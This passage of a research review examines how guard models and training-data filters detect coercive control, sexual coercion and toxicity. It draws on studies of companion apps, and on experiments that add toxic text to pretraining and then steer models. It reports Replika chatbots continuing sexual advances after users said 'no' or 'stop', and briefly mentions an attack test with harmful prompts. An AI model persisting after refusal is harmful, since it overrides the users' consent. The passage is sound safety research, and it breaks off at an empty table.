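The three general models had only the definitions of the 13 harms and reached an F1 of 57% to 69% on control, which suggests that a model can detect it without special training. A developer could have such a model label a sample of text for control and train a smaller filter on the labels, as Mendu and colleagues did for other harms. Manipulation would be harder, since none of the three scored above 36% on it and CompanionGuard reached only 46.15%.

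CompanionGuard's 78.12% on control is the best result in the table, but the test favours it. The same process, with the same simulated user and judge, generated its training and test dialogues. The test set also averages only about 41 unsafe excerpts per category, so a few different answers would noticeably change the score. Its binary F1 is less impressive than it seems, because 62% of the excerpts are unsafe and a system that flagged every excerpt would score 76%.

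The labels also come from a model, Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed closely with human annotators on whether a dialogue was unsafe (Cohen's kappa of 0.95 on 390 sampled dialogues). But the model was told which harm each dialogue was designed to provoke. When it classified the test excerpts without that hint, it agreed with the safe and unsafe labels only 72% of the time. Some of the difference may come from cutting the dialogues into excerpts. Still, a training-data filter gets no such hint, so the kappa of 0.95 is a poor guide to how reliably a model would find coercion in a web crawl.

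### Real conversations

Liao and colleagues also tested CompanionGuard on two collections of real conversations. One is CompanionHarm, a 2026 benchmark of 1,391 dialogues, 420 of them unsafe, labelled under the same 13 categories. CompanionGuard's binary F1 fell to 41.96% on this benchmark. It flagged an estimated 32% of the unsafe dialogues and 8% of the safe ones, based on the reported accuracy. In the synthetic test, it flagged 74% of the unsafe dialogues.

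The classifier's advantage in identifying the type of harm almost disappeared. Its average F1 across the 13 harms and the safe class was 19.11%, against 17.34% for Llama Guard 3 with the same categories. Liao and colleagues don't give a separate result for control, so the classifier's high score on synthetic dialogues is weak evidence that it would recognise control in real ones.

The other collection, *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026), contains 2,123 Replika conversations from Reddit, labelled with eight harms, including control and manipulation, or as harmless. CompanionGuard did better here, with a binary F1 of 59.32%. But because 78% of the conversations are unsafe, that score means it found at most 54% of the unsafe ones, and it could have reached 54% only by also flagging every harmless conversation.

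The 20 judges that Ren and colleagues tested were general language models and variants, not guard models or training-data filters. GPT-4o had the highest precision on control, at 91%, but 11 of the 20 were below 80%. On manipulation, the highest precision was 75%. Ren and colleagues don't report recall for each category, so a judge with high precision on control might still have missed most cases of it.

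The judges also differed widely on harmless conversations. Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90% of them as harmful, while one version of Qwen3 flagged 3%. If a developer used such a model to label training data, the amount of harmless text removed could depend heavily on which model they chose.

Ren and colleagues selected conversations in a way that makes their benchmark less informative about quiet coercion. Three language models screened 43,851 conversations, and three more models checked those that at least two of the first three had called unsafe. Only conversations that at least four of the six models called unsafe could enter the benchmark, so a controlling conversation that three or more models missed was left out. The 465 conversations labelled harmless are also unusual, because at least four models had wrongly flagged them.

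One person labelled the conversations, and their labels agreed moderately with the models' most common answer (kappa = 0.59). The annotator revised the labels after looking at the models' answers. This may have corrected some mistakes, but it makes the labels less independent of the models that Ren and colleagues then tested.

The conversations average only seven messages, which is too short to show a lasting pattern. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined longer histories for emotional overreliance, meaning reliance on an AI companion that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. In 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, signs of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but only 9.8% of the users' messages. A classifier that sampled a few messages from each conversation could easily miss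 them.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that judging each reply separately can overlook this kind of risk, because a supportive reply may be harmless by itself but many replies that encourage a user to withdraw from other people can deepen dependence. Open models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, so automatic detection is feasible for some relational patterns. But the study measured how users relied on their companions, and observed relational harm in only 10.5% of conversations. It doesn't show how well the same models would detect a companion's attempts at control.

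### The difficulty of adding a category

Adding control to a taxonomy creates another problem, because people who try to stop coercion describe the same tactics as people who use it. A filter would have to distinguish text about control, such as a survivor's account, from text that promotes or enacts it.

Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, encountered this problem with a guard for AI agents. They wrote 110 prompts, half asking for help manipulating someone and half from people who want help with a relationship that may be manipulative. A small local model answered them, and GPT-4o mini labelled the answers using a codebook based partly on Stark's work. The codebook includes tactics such as isolation and relationship exclusivity, which means persuading people that they need nobody else. A gate blocked answers that scored high for harm or contained certain tactics.

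In the main experiment, the gate had information on which prompts came from would-be manipulators and checked only the answers to those. When Tan and colleagues removed this information, the gate blocked 38 answers to manipulators and one answer to a potential victim. That user had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that nobody else understood them. The answer explained what was wrong with such language, but the judge marked it as relationship exclusivity and gave it a high harm score.

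This is one case among 55, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 10%. Even a low rate could matter if far more web pages discuss coercion than promote it. Suppose there are 50 pages of discussion for every page that teaches someone to control a partner, and a filter catches 70% of the harmful pages but wrongly flags 2% of the discussion pages. Only about 41% of the pages it removes would be harmful. The rest would include advice and testimony that could help a model recognise coercion.

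People also found the distinction difficult. Three annotators judged 60 answers from the benchmark. They often disagreed on whether an answer meaningfully helped someone manipulate another person. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.49, well below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. They weren't generally careless, since alpha was 0.90 on whether the model had refused. They had trouble with answers that could pass as ordinary relationship advice.

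A filter trained on such labels would learn from examples that people disagree about. More training for the annotators could help. The two people who coded excerpts for Zhang and colleagues reached a kappa above 0.67 in every category after working on the codebook together. Their task was probably easier, since they judged how Replika treated its user, while Tan's annotators judged how advice might affect a third person.

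The position paper *Responsible AI for AI companions must actively combat violence toward intimate partners* recommends involving survivors of partner violence in building benchmarks, and it calls for more detailed taxonomies for identifying patterns over long interactions. Survivors could contribute examples that general annotators would miss, such as a routine question that is threatening because of what happened last time. But their help wouldn't remove the need for context, because a single polite sentence gives a survivor no more information than it gives anyone else.

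### From guard models to training-data filters

All the guard model results in these studies come from chats. No published study appears to measure directly how well training-data filters detect coercive control, so applying these results to filters is an inference. The audit by Stranisci and colleagues ran filters and guard models on the same web text, but it looked at single sentences and had no category for coercion. The guard models also received each sentence as if a user had typed it, even though it came from a web page.

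It seems reasonable to infer that word lists and fastText classifiers also miss calm, controlling messages. Llama Guard 3 has eight billion parameters and can process a whole conversation, yet it missed most of the unsafe excerpts in CompanionSafe. The simpler filters use much less information, and they can't connect a request for check-ins with a remark about a sister several messages later or identify who needs whose permission.

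Other coercive text may be easier to filter than these chats. A forum post that teaches people to control their partners has to explain the purpose of each tactic, so its language may be more explicit than the chat messages. It may also contain insults or sexual words, so the C4 word list could remove some coercive threads by accident. This would tend to leave the more polite examples in the data.

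The *Beam Model Technical Report* promises filtering for individual harms in future but doesn't say which harms. A developer could test how an existing filter handles coercion without building a new one. People with experience of coercive control could label 200 coercive passages from forums, published messages and fiction, keeping enough of each text to show the pattern. The developer would then run the filter with its usual threshold and method of dividing pages. If it removed 60 of the 200 passages, its recall on that collection would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37%. The developer could also run it on survivors' accounts and on caring messages with similar wording to measure how much harmless text it removes.

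## Sexual content, fiction and roleplay

Many training-data filters look for sexual text, but most of them detect explicitness, meaning how openly a text describes sex. They can therefore miss sexual coercion in text that isn't explicit, and they can flag explicit text that involves no coercion.

### Explicitness, consent and kind of text

Consent, meaning whether the people in a text freely agree to what happens, is separate from explicitness. It also matters whether the text is fiction, educational material or a conversation, such as a chat between a user and a companion app. A developer of a children's product may want to remove every explicit text, but one worried about coercion might keep an explicit story about a happy couple and remove a story that presents pressure as romance, even if that story contains no sexual words.

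The table shows predictions of what three filters would do with each combination, based on how the filters work rather than on a test. The word list removes a page for a single match, as C4's does. The blocklist contains the addresses of adult sites. The classifier resembles HarmFormer, which Mendu and colleagues trained to separate toxic pages from topical ones.

| Text | Word list | Adult-site blocklist | Trained classifier |
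|---|---|---|---|
| **Fiction** | | | |
| Explicit, consensual: a wedding night in graphic detail | Removes | Removes only on a listed site | Removes |
| Explicit, non-consensual: a graphic rape scene | Removes | Removes only on a listed site | Removes |
| Not explicit, consensual: a romance that ends with a kiss | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Not explicit, non-consensual: a boss wears down an assistant, and the scene fades out | Keeps | Keeps | Probably keeps |
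| **Education** | | | |
| Explicit, consensual: a detailed sexual health guide | Removes | Keeps | Keeps if it recognises topical text |
| Explicit, non-consensual: a survivor's detailed testimony | Removes | Keeps | Uncertain |
| Not explicit, consensual: a lesson on asking before a kiss | Removes if "sex" appears | Keeps | Keeps |
| Not explicit, non-consensual: a leaflet on recognising pressure | Removes if "sex" appears | Keeps | Keeps |
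| **Exchange** | | | |
| Explicit, consensual: erotic roleplay between adults | Removes | Removes only on a listed site | Removes |
| Explicit, non-consensual: a chatbot continues a graphic scene after "stop" | Removes | Removes only on a listed site | Removes |
| Not explicit, consensual: mutual flirting | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Not explicit, non-consensual: repeated requests for a photo after a refusal | Keeps | Keeps | Probably keeps |

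The word list doesn't account for consent. It would remove the survivor's testimony and keep the story about the boss, when a developer worried about coercion would want the opposite. It also measures explicitness poorly, because a graphic scene written in euphemisms may contain no listed word. The blocklist would treat two copies of the same story differently if one were on an adult site and the other on a general fiction archive. It can't check a private chat log, because the log has no web address.

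Of the three, only the classifier could take consent into account, and whether it does depends on its labels. Mendu and colleagues define toxic sexual content as graphic exploitation material, text that makes non-consensual acts seem normal, and commercialised underage content. Consent-focused relationship education counts as topical. Taken literally, this definition leaves out ordinary pornography made by and for adults, but their example of a toxic page is a pornography site, and their analysis counts explicit pornography as toxic. The labels therefore seem to depend largely on explicitness, even though the written definition is partly about consent. The definition also doesn't explain how to treat fiction, so a labeller would have to decide whether a novel with a rape scene makes rape seem normal.

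### Sexual text in three corpora

The table shows the share of Mendu and colleagues' web pages that GPT-4o labelled as toxic or topical for sexual content.

| Corpus | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Explicit pornography presumably makes up about 1.7% of all pages in Common Crawl, which is 78% of the 2.2% with toxic sexual content. The team reports the 78% as a share of "overall toxic content", but that can't be right, because 4.1% of pages were toxic for any harm and those with toxic sexual content are at most 54% of them.

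For C4 and FineWeb, the team gives a single figure of 52% for subtler patterns, such as racy descriptions that sexualise people, without saying what it is a percentage of. If it is also a share of the toxic sexual pages, subtler text makes up about 0.26% of all pages in C4 and 0.47% in FineWeb. In Common Crawl, toxic sexual pages that aren't explicit pornography make up about 0.48%. On this reading, subtler text is about as common in FineWeb as in Common Crawl, and a bit more than half as common in C4. Explicit pornography would be much rarer in both filtered corpora than in Common Crawl, at most 0.24% of pages in C4 and 0.43% in FineWeb.

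These estimates depend on a guess about the denominators. They also don't measure coercion, because a racy description of a celebrity sexualises someone without showing anyone being pressured. The published breakdown doesn't show whether the corpora contain a lot of sexual coercion or very little.

C4's share of topical sexual pages is the same as Common Crawl's, while its share for each of the other four harms is roughly twice as high. The team attributes those increases to C4 having more pages on subjects such as news, health and law. FineWeb's share of topical sexual pages is nearly three times Common Crawl's, similar to its increase for the other harms. The most likely explanation for the lack of an increase in C4 is that its word list removed sexual health and relationship advice along with the pornography, but the comparison can't prove this because the corpora differ in other ways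 too.

### How a high F1 can hide missed coercion

HarmFormer's F1 of 0.91 on toxic sexual content came with a recall of 0.88. Suppose 78% of the toxic sexual pages in its test set were explicit pornography, as in Common Crawl. If HarmFormer found all of the pornography, every page it missed would come from the other 22%, and its recall on those would be

(0.88 − 0.78) / 0.22 ≈ 45%

It would be more realistic to assume that it also missed some pornography. A recall of 95% on pornography and 63% on everything else would give the same overall figure:

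0.78 × 0.95 + 0.22 × 0.63 ≈ 0.88

If the same classifier were then run on a corpus in which subtler text made up 52% of the toxic sexual pages, its recall would fall to

0.48 × 0.95 + 0.52 × 0.63 ≈ 0.78

In this example, the same classifier misses 22% of the toxic sexual pages instead of 12%. The real test set came from all three corpora, and Mendu and colleagues don't break down its sexual pages, so the actual figures could be better or worse.

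Coercion without explicit language would have even less effect on the score. If it made up 2% of the toxic sexual pages, a classifier that missed all of it would lose only two percentage points of recall. If GPT-4o had labelled those pages safe, missing them would not lower HarmFormer's score at all. To measure what a classifier misses, a developer could have people label pages for explicitness and consent separately, then report recall for each combination.

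### A "sexual coercion" list that doesn't check for consent

Explicit words can also lead to the opposite error, in which a system mistakes consensual text for coercion. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched about 1.5 million English messages from users of chatbot demonstration and comparison sites for eight kinds of mistreatment of chatbots, including one they call sexual coercion. Their detector is a list of text patterns, built to audit chat logs rather than to filter a pretraining corpus or guard a deployed model. Its errors are still relevant here because the researchers suggest that screening users' opening messages would be an efficient way to filter training data.

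Ten patterns define sexual coercion. They match phrases such as "erotic roleplay", "nsfw", "sexting" and "sexually explicit", regardless of whether anyone objected. A question about what "nsfw" means would match, and so would a carer's question about how to help a patient "take off her bra" after shoulder surgery. But a message like "If you loved me, you'd do it. Everyone else's girlfriend does" matches none of the patterns.

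The detector has a rough safeguard against pasted text. In messages of more than 800 characters, the first match counts only if it falls in the first 400 or the last 200. This removed 21.5% of the would-be matches for sexual coercion. It helps with long passages from books, but a short erotic scene between two willing characters would still match.

The patterns flagged 0.45% of messages, or roughly 6,700. A language model judged 57 of 78 sampled flags to be correct, a precision of 73.1%. The category also covers soliciting explicit content from the chatbot, so a plain request for an erotic story could count as correct, and the share of flagged messages that were coercive may be lower than 73.1%. The researchers' human check of the model's judgments didn't include this category. One researcher also read 29 messages that neither the patterns nor OpenAI's moderation labels had flagged and found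 mistreatment in four, including one case of coercion in explicit roleplay.

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) bases its rules on harm to others instead of vocabulary. It describes a post-training method meant to make models more helpful on sensitive requests. A model rewrites each request to bring out a legitimate need, uses the rewrite to improve its own first answer, and then trains on the improved answers. The general rules for rewriting, drawn from moral philosophy, allow restriction only to prevent demonstrable harm to others, so perceived immorality isn't enough. When only the user's own interests are at stake, the model may check that a choice is informed and voluntary but shouldn't override it.

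These general rules don't mention sexual consent, but it is central to how they apply in practice. They give no reason to refuse a request for an explicit story about two willing adults, because it harms nobody else. A request for ways to wear down a reluctant girlfriend threatens another person, even if it is politely worded. Zeng's patterns would probably flag the story request and miss the one about the girlfriend.

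The rules would be harder to apply to a training corpus. They require the model to choose the most benign plausible reading unless harm to others is clear. Much coercive writing has a plausible benign reading, so a filter that followed the same rule would keep most of it. The rules also cover how a model should handle a request, but a filter has to classify pages that may not contain one.

### Unwanted advances from Replika

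Consent is easier to observe when a user says no. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) analysed 800 Google Play reviews that complained of sexual harassment by the companion app Replika. The most common specific complaint, in 177 reviews (22.1%), was that the chatbot persisted with sexual behaviour despite the user's discomfort. Some users reported that it ignored "no" and "stop".

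The 22.1% is a share of harassment complaints, not of Replika's users or reviews. The researchers started with 154,315 English reviews from 2017 to 2023. They dropped very short and very long ones, kept 35,105 that a sentiment classifier rated as negative, and used GPT-3.5 to pick out those that described harassment. It picked 1,040, and human readers rejected 240, leaving 800. The 177 complaints of persistence are about 0.1% of the reviews originally collected.

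Persistence may still have been common. Most people never review an app, and the longest reviews, which the researchers left out to save money, may have been the most detailed. Of the 800 reviews, 317 were too vague to classify, and 37% of the remaining 483 complained of persistence.

Many of the complaints were about a breach of consent rather than explicit content itself. Some users had chosen a "brother" or "friend" setting and still received advances. Others had paid for the romantic partner setting and found the chatbot far more sexual than they wanted. Users complained about the roleplay feature in only 23 reviews.

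As with coercive control, a classifier would need the earlier messages to detect this behaviour. "Come on, just one picture" could be playful between two people flirting, but it is persistence if the other person has already refused twice.

A test with simulated users also suggests that explicitness and harm are separate. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, GPT-5 judged 48.6% of Replika's replies harmful in risky sexual roleplay, but only 2.1% in consensual sexual roleplay. These percentages are consistent with 70 and 3 harmful replies out of 144 in each group. GPT-5's safety labels matched human labels on 86.8% of a sample of 250 replies, so labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. If both sets of conversations used sexual vocabulary, a word list would have flagged both.

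### Too much and too little on Character.AI

Users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with characters that other users have created, complained about both unwanted sexual content and too little of it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,078 posts from seven Reddit communities. Some users were annoyed or distressed when characters turned an ordinary story sexual, including in roleplays about a parent and child. One posted a chatbot's description of coercive sexual behaviour with a warning to other readers. But the researchers found it "far more common" for users to be frustrated by too little sexual content.

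They don't give counts for either complaint, so it isn't clear how much more common one was than the other. The platform had also tightened its restrictions on sexual replies in the preceding years, which would produce complaints about too little sexual content. People who post about Character.AI on Reddit may want different things from users who don't.

The two complaints are compatible. People who wanted more sexual content objected that the platform interrupted scenes they had chosen, while people who wanted less mostly objected to scenes they hadn't chosen. Making the filter stricter or looser about explicit content would help one group and hurt the other. A system that tracked what each user had agreed to could help both, though it would still need separate rules for minors.

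Kieserman and colleagues also collected 5.8 million of the descriptions that creators write to set up their characters, and analysed 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random. The percentages below are shares of each sample.

| Feature of the description | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up an intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
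| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

The researchers note that the violent descriptions generally aren't very graphic. In one, a boyfriend slaps and shouts at the user, followed by a question about whether the two love each other. A filter based on a list of sexual words would probably not remove this description. Character.AI uses a basic keyword filter to stop creators from entering slurs and profanity, but the researchers found a character described as a paedophile, which was still on the site several months after they reported it.

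This material could end up in a pretraining corpus. The researchers collected the descriptions from public pages without logging in or running scripts, so an ordinary web crawler could have copied them too. It is less clear whether developers should remove it, because unequal power is a common theme in romantic fiction and many users choose these characters because they enjoy it. A filter that removed every story about a domineering lover would remove a lot of ordinary romance. A narrower filter would have to distinguish stories that present abuse as love from stories that criticise it, which is at least as hard as telling a news report from hate speech.

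### Is fan fiction to blame?

One Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' study guessed that Character.AI's chatbots had learned their unwanted advances from "dubcon" (dubious consent) fan fiction, in which it is unclear whether a character freely agrees to sex. The guess is plausible, because a language model trained on stories in which "no" is followed by a seduction learns to continue that way. But the study presents it only as one user's speculation, and the advances could have several other causes.

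Fine-tuning could also make a chatbot more flirtatious. By August 2021, Replika was running on a version of GPT-2 that the company had fine-tuned on user feedback. If users who wanted erotic chat gave flirtatious replies high ratings, the training could have made the chatbot more flirtatious with everyone. Two Character.AI users similarly suspected that the characters were learning from other people's conversations. A developer could test for this effect by giving the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning.

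The character's own instructions are another possible cause. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) examined 2.1 million greetings, the opening messages that creators write for their characters and that also prompt the model. The greetings often portray the user as less powerful than the other characters. Such greetings invite domineering replies, which a model could have learned to write from published romance novels as easily as from fan fiction. Instructions are a less obvious explanation for advances in family roleplay, although Kieserman and colleagues found that some descriptions of supposedly non-romantic characters were sexually suggestive too.

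Product design probably contributed to the complaints about Replika. Namvarpour and colleagues compared the monthly share of reviews that complained of harassment with the app's history. The share rose in September 2022, when the app's avatars began sending selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars. It peaked at 2.97%, apparently in December 2022, when male avatars began sending erotic selfies too. (The paper's text gives December 2023, but its data end two months earlier.) In 93 of the 800 reviews, users complained that the chatbot made romantic or sexual advances and then asked them to pay to continue. Complaints fell after the company restricted erotic roleplay in response to media criticism and action by Italy's data protection authority.

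This timing is good evidence that product decisions affected how often users received unwanted advances. It doesn't show where the model learned to make them, because a new feature can bring out behaviour that was already there. Complaints had also increased earlier, around the time Replika moved from human-written scripts to generated text, which suggests training text played some part but doesn't show which text.

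Testing the fan fiction theory would start with checking whether the corpus contains such stories. Outsiders can't do this for Character.AI, whose training text isn't public, and neither study of user complaints examined a training corpus. But anyone could search an open corpus such as Dolma for the addresses of fan fiction archives. Writers on sites such as Archive of Our Own tag their stories in great detail, so the tags could help identify stories with dubious consent if the tags survived text extraction or the researcher could look up the original pages. The same tags could provide labels for a classifier that judges consent separately from explicitness, although writers may apply them inconsistently or object to this use of their work.

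Finding the stories would show only that the model could have learned from them. To test whether they cause unwanted advances, a developer would need to train at least three models that differ only in their fiction:

1. The first model trains on the full corpus.
2. The second trains on the same corpus, but with other romantic fiction of similar length and explicitness in place of the stories with dubious consent.
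3. The third trains on the same corpus, but with non-romantic fiction in place of all the romance.

All three models would then get the same fine-tuning, character prompts and product settings. Simulated users would hold friendly conversations with each model and refuse any advance. The developer would count how often each model made an advance and how often it continued after a refusal. If only the third model made fewer advances than the first, romance in general would be a more likely cause of the advances than dubious consent. If the second model made about as many advances as the first but stopped more often when refused, stories with dubious consent would be a likely cause of models continuing after a refusal.

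The developer would need many conversations to detect a small difference between models. If one model made an unwanted advance in 5% of conversations and another in 3%, it would take about 1,500 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The developer would also have to train each version several times, because two models trained on identical text can behave differently by chance.

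## How filtering changes toxic output and the recognition of toxicity

Removing toxic text from a pretraining corpus makes the finished model produce less of it, but also makes the model worse at recognising toxic text that someone else has written. Both effects occur because the model learns both skills from the same text. For example, a forum thread full of insults trains a model to write insults, but it also trains the model to recognise them, because predicting how people will reply to an insult requires the model to represent the earlier post as an insult.

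An assistant has to recognize abuse before it can help the target or refuse to join in. Many guard models are language models fine-tuned to classify text, so filtering a base model's training data could also weaken a guard built from that model.

### Filtering C4 and the Pile

Later work on this trade-off builds on *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), for which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. For the toxicity tests, they scored every document with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried C4's word list, a quality classifier, and an inverse filter that removes the least toxic documents.

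The team measured toxic output by having each model continue sentence openings many times and counting the continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher. They measured recognition by training each model further on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and testing it on new ones. The table shows average percentage changes compared with training on unfiltered C4.

| Filter applied to C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition |
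|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse filter (removes the least toxic text) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| C4 word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Strictest quality filter | 45.6% | +9.6% | +1.8% |

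On C4, the strictest toxicity filter halved the model's toxic output but made it 5.2% worse at recognizing toxicity. On the Pile, the same threshold reduced toxic output by 31.1% and recognition by 2.7%. Moderate filtering offered a better trade-off on C4, where a threshold of 0.5 achieved two-thirds of the strictest filter's reduction in toxic output with about a third of the loss in recognition.

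On difficult text, the loss was much larger than the 5.2% average. The recognition score is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. On the hardest test set, which comes from a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 15.8% to 24.4%, an increase of about half. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly subtle and implicit hate speech, the score fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. Each model had trained on labelled examples before these tests, but this extra training didn't fully make up for what the filter had removed.

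Lost data alone is unlikely to explain why recognition got worse after toxicity filtering. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the corpus, but the strictest quality filter removed 54% and recognition improved slightly. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a more direct test in small models, though it measured social bias instead of recognition. Deleting the toxic sentences from the corpus reduced bias significantly, while deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt general performance as much but didn't reduce bias as much.

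A bigger problem is that Perspective was used both to select the text to remove and to score the output, so the experiment shows that the models produced less of what Perspective detects. Since Perspective can give calm coercion very low scores, a model could have produced as much of it as before without affecting the results. Using Perspective for both tasks also makes the comparison with the word list a bit unfair. Filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic output by nearly as much as the list while removing a third less text, but the list would probably have done better if the output had been scored another way.

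### Why quality filtering made output more toxic

Quality filtering increased toxic output by 7% to 11% at all four thresholds. The quality classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia and books, and in the Pile, books contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. Removing books from the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2%, while removing Wikipedia increased it by 4.2%. But removing the highest-quality text from C4 also increased toxic output, by 9.7%, so the resemblance to books can't fully explain the increase.

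The size of the increase is also uncertain. Longpre and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat their training runs, and they report slightly different scores for unfiltered C4 in their toxicity and quality comparisons. If we measure the quality-filtered models against the other set of scores, the increase is only about 3% to 6%. Even so, a quality filter is a poor substitute for a toxicity filter. This fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that simple quality classifiers keep most of the sentences that toxicity filters flag.

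### Adding toxic text back

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested the trade-off by adding toxic text rather than removing it. They started with a nearly finished one-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on Dolma, a dataset already filtered for toxicity. For the last four billion tokens of training, they replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that Dolma's filter had rejected. The model became better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, and it also produced more toxic text.

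When the team added only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit, recognition didn't improve. This is good evidence that the toxic sentences made the difference, and that the model wasn't just benefiting from seeing more forum posts. (The team's main interest was a training method that lets a model read toxic text without learning to write it.)

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how the trade-off changes after post-training in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models from scratch on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The resulting corpora contained 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

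The base models behaved as expected from Longpre's results. As the share of 4chan text rose, they got better at recognizing toxicity and also produced more of it, at least up to a 20% share. The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it generates text. The table compares the models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is Perspective's score, from 0 to 100, for text the models wrote in response to ToxiGen prompts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

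| Method | Toxicity, 0% 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 0% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
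| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any intervention, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less than half as toxic as the clean model, and less toxic than even a strongly steered clean model. Weak steering barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text. When the share of 4chan text rose above 10%, toxicity under steering started to increase again, but it stayed below the clean model's.

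The benefit depended heavily on the method. The two models differed by less than two points after fine-tuning on instructions, and by 11 points after DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Developers usually rely on fine-tuning and some form of preference or reinforcement learning, so the steering results probably overstate what they would gain from adding toxic text.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 10% 4chan text. With only 200 prompts, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

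### A more separable internal feature

The proposed explanation is that a model trained on more toxic text has a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Language models seem to represent many concepts as directions in the space of their internal activity. A model usually learns more concepts than this space has dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

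entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a vector of length 1. A value of 0 means the concept is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another concept.

Steering is less precise when the toxicity direction overlaps with the directions for other concepts. If steering moves the model's activity by 5 units along the toxicity direction, it also moves it by 4 units along a direction with an overlap of 0.8, but by only 2 units along one with an overlap of 0.4. With lower overlap, a developer can steer harder before damaging anything else.

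The team tested how entanglement depends on training data in a tiny transformer whose internal activity had only four dimensions. It had to learn 12 patterns. Twelve directions in four dimensions can't all be far apart, and at least one pair must have an overlap of

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

or more. In practice, common patterns had an entanglement of about 0.8. Rare patterns started out higher and approached that level as the team added more examples of them. In a heavily filtered corpus, toxicity would be like one of these rare patterns.

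For the Olmo models, the team trained probes (simple linear classifiers) on the activity of each model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. Each probe learned to separate toxic from harmless ToxiGen text using one head. The average probe was about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The gain is small, but the 4chan-trained model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, and steering uses only the best 30.

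Probe accuracy measures how easily a classifier can detect toxicity in the model's activity, not how much toxicity overlaps with other concepts. Li and colleagues measured this entanglement only in the tiny transformer. Strong steering increased the loss of the model trained with 10% 4chan text by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, although lower entanglement alone should have made the increase smaller. The same steering setting may have pushed that model's activity further. The better trade-off under steering is well supported for these models, but the reason for it is less certain.

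It is also unclear how much of this applies to larger models, because all three text experiments used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model has more dimensions, so a rare concept might get its own direction without extra examples, but it also learns more concepts, which would crowd the space again. A good test would be to train two much larger models, one with 0% toxic text and one with 10%, and then give both ordinary post-training.

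### Dose and response in image models

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) attributes most AI-generated intimate images made without consent to a few open image models trained on web data that included pornography. Those models also lacked other safeguards, so their history can't show how much the training data affected their output.

In a controlled experiment for *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on corpora with different shares of unsafe images, such as those showing violence or nudity. Each model then produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content, and a classifier evaluated the results.

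| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images in output |
|---|---|
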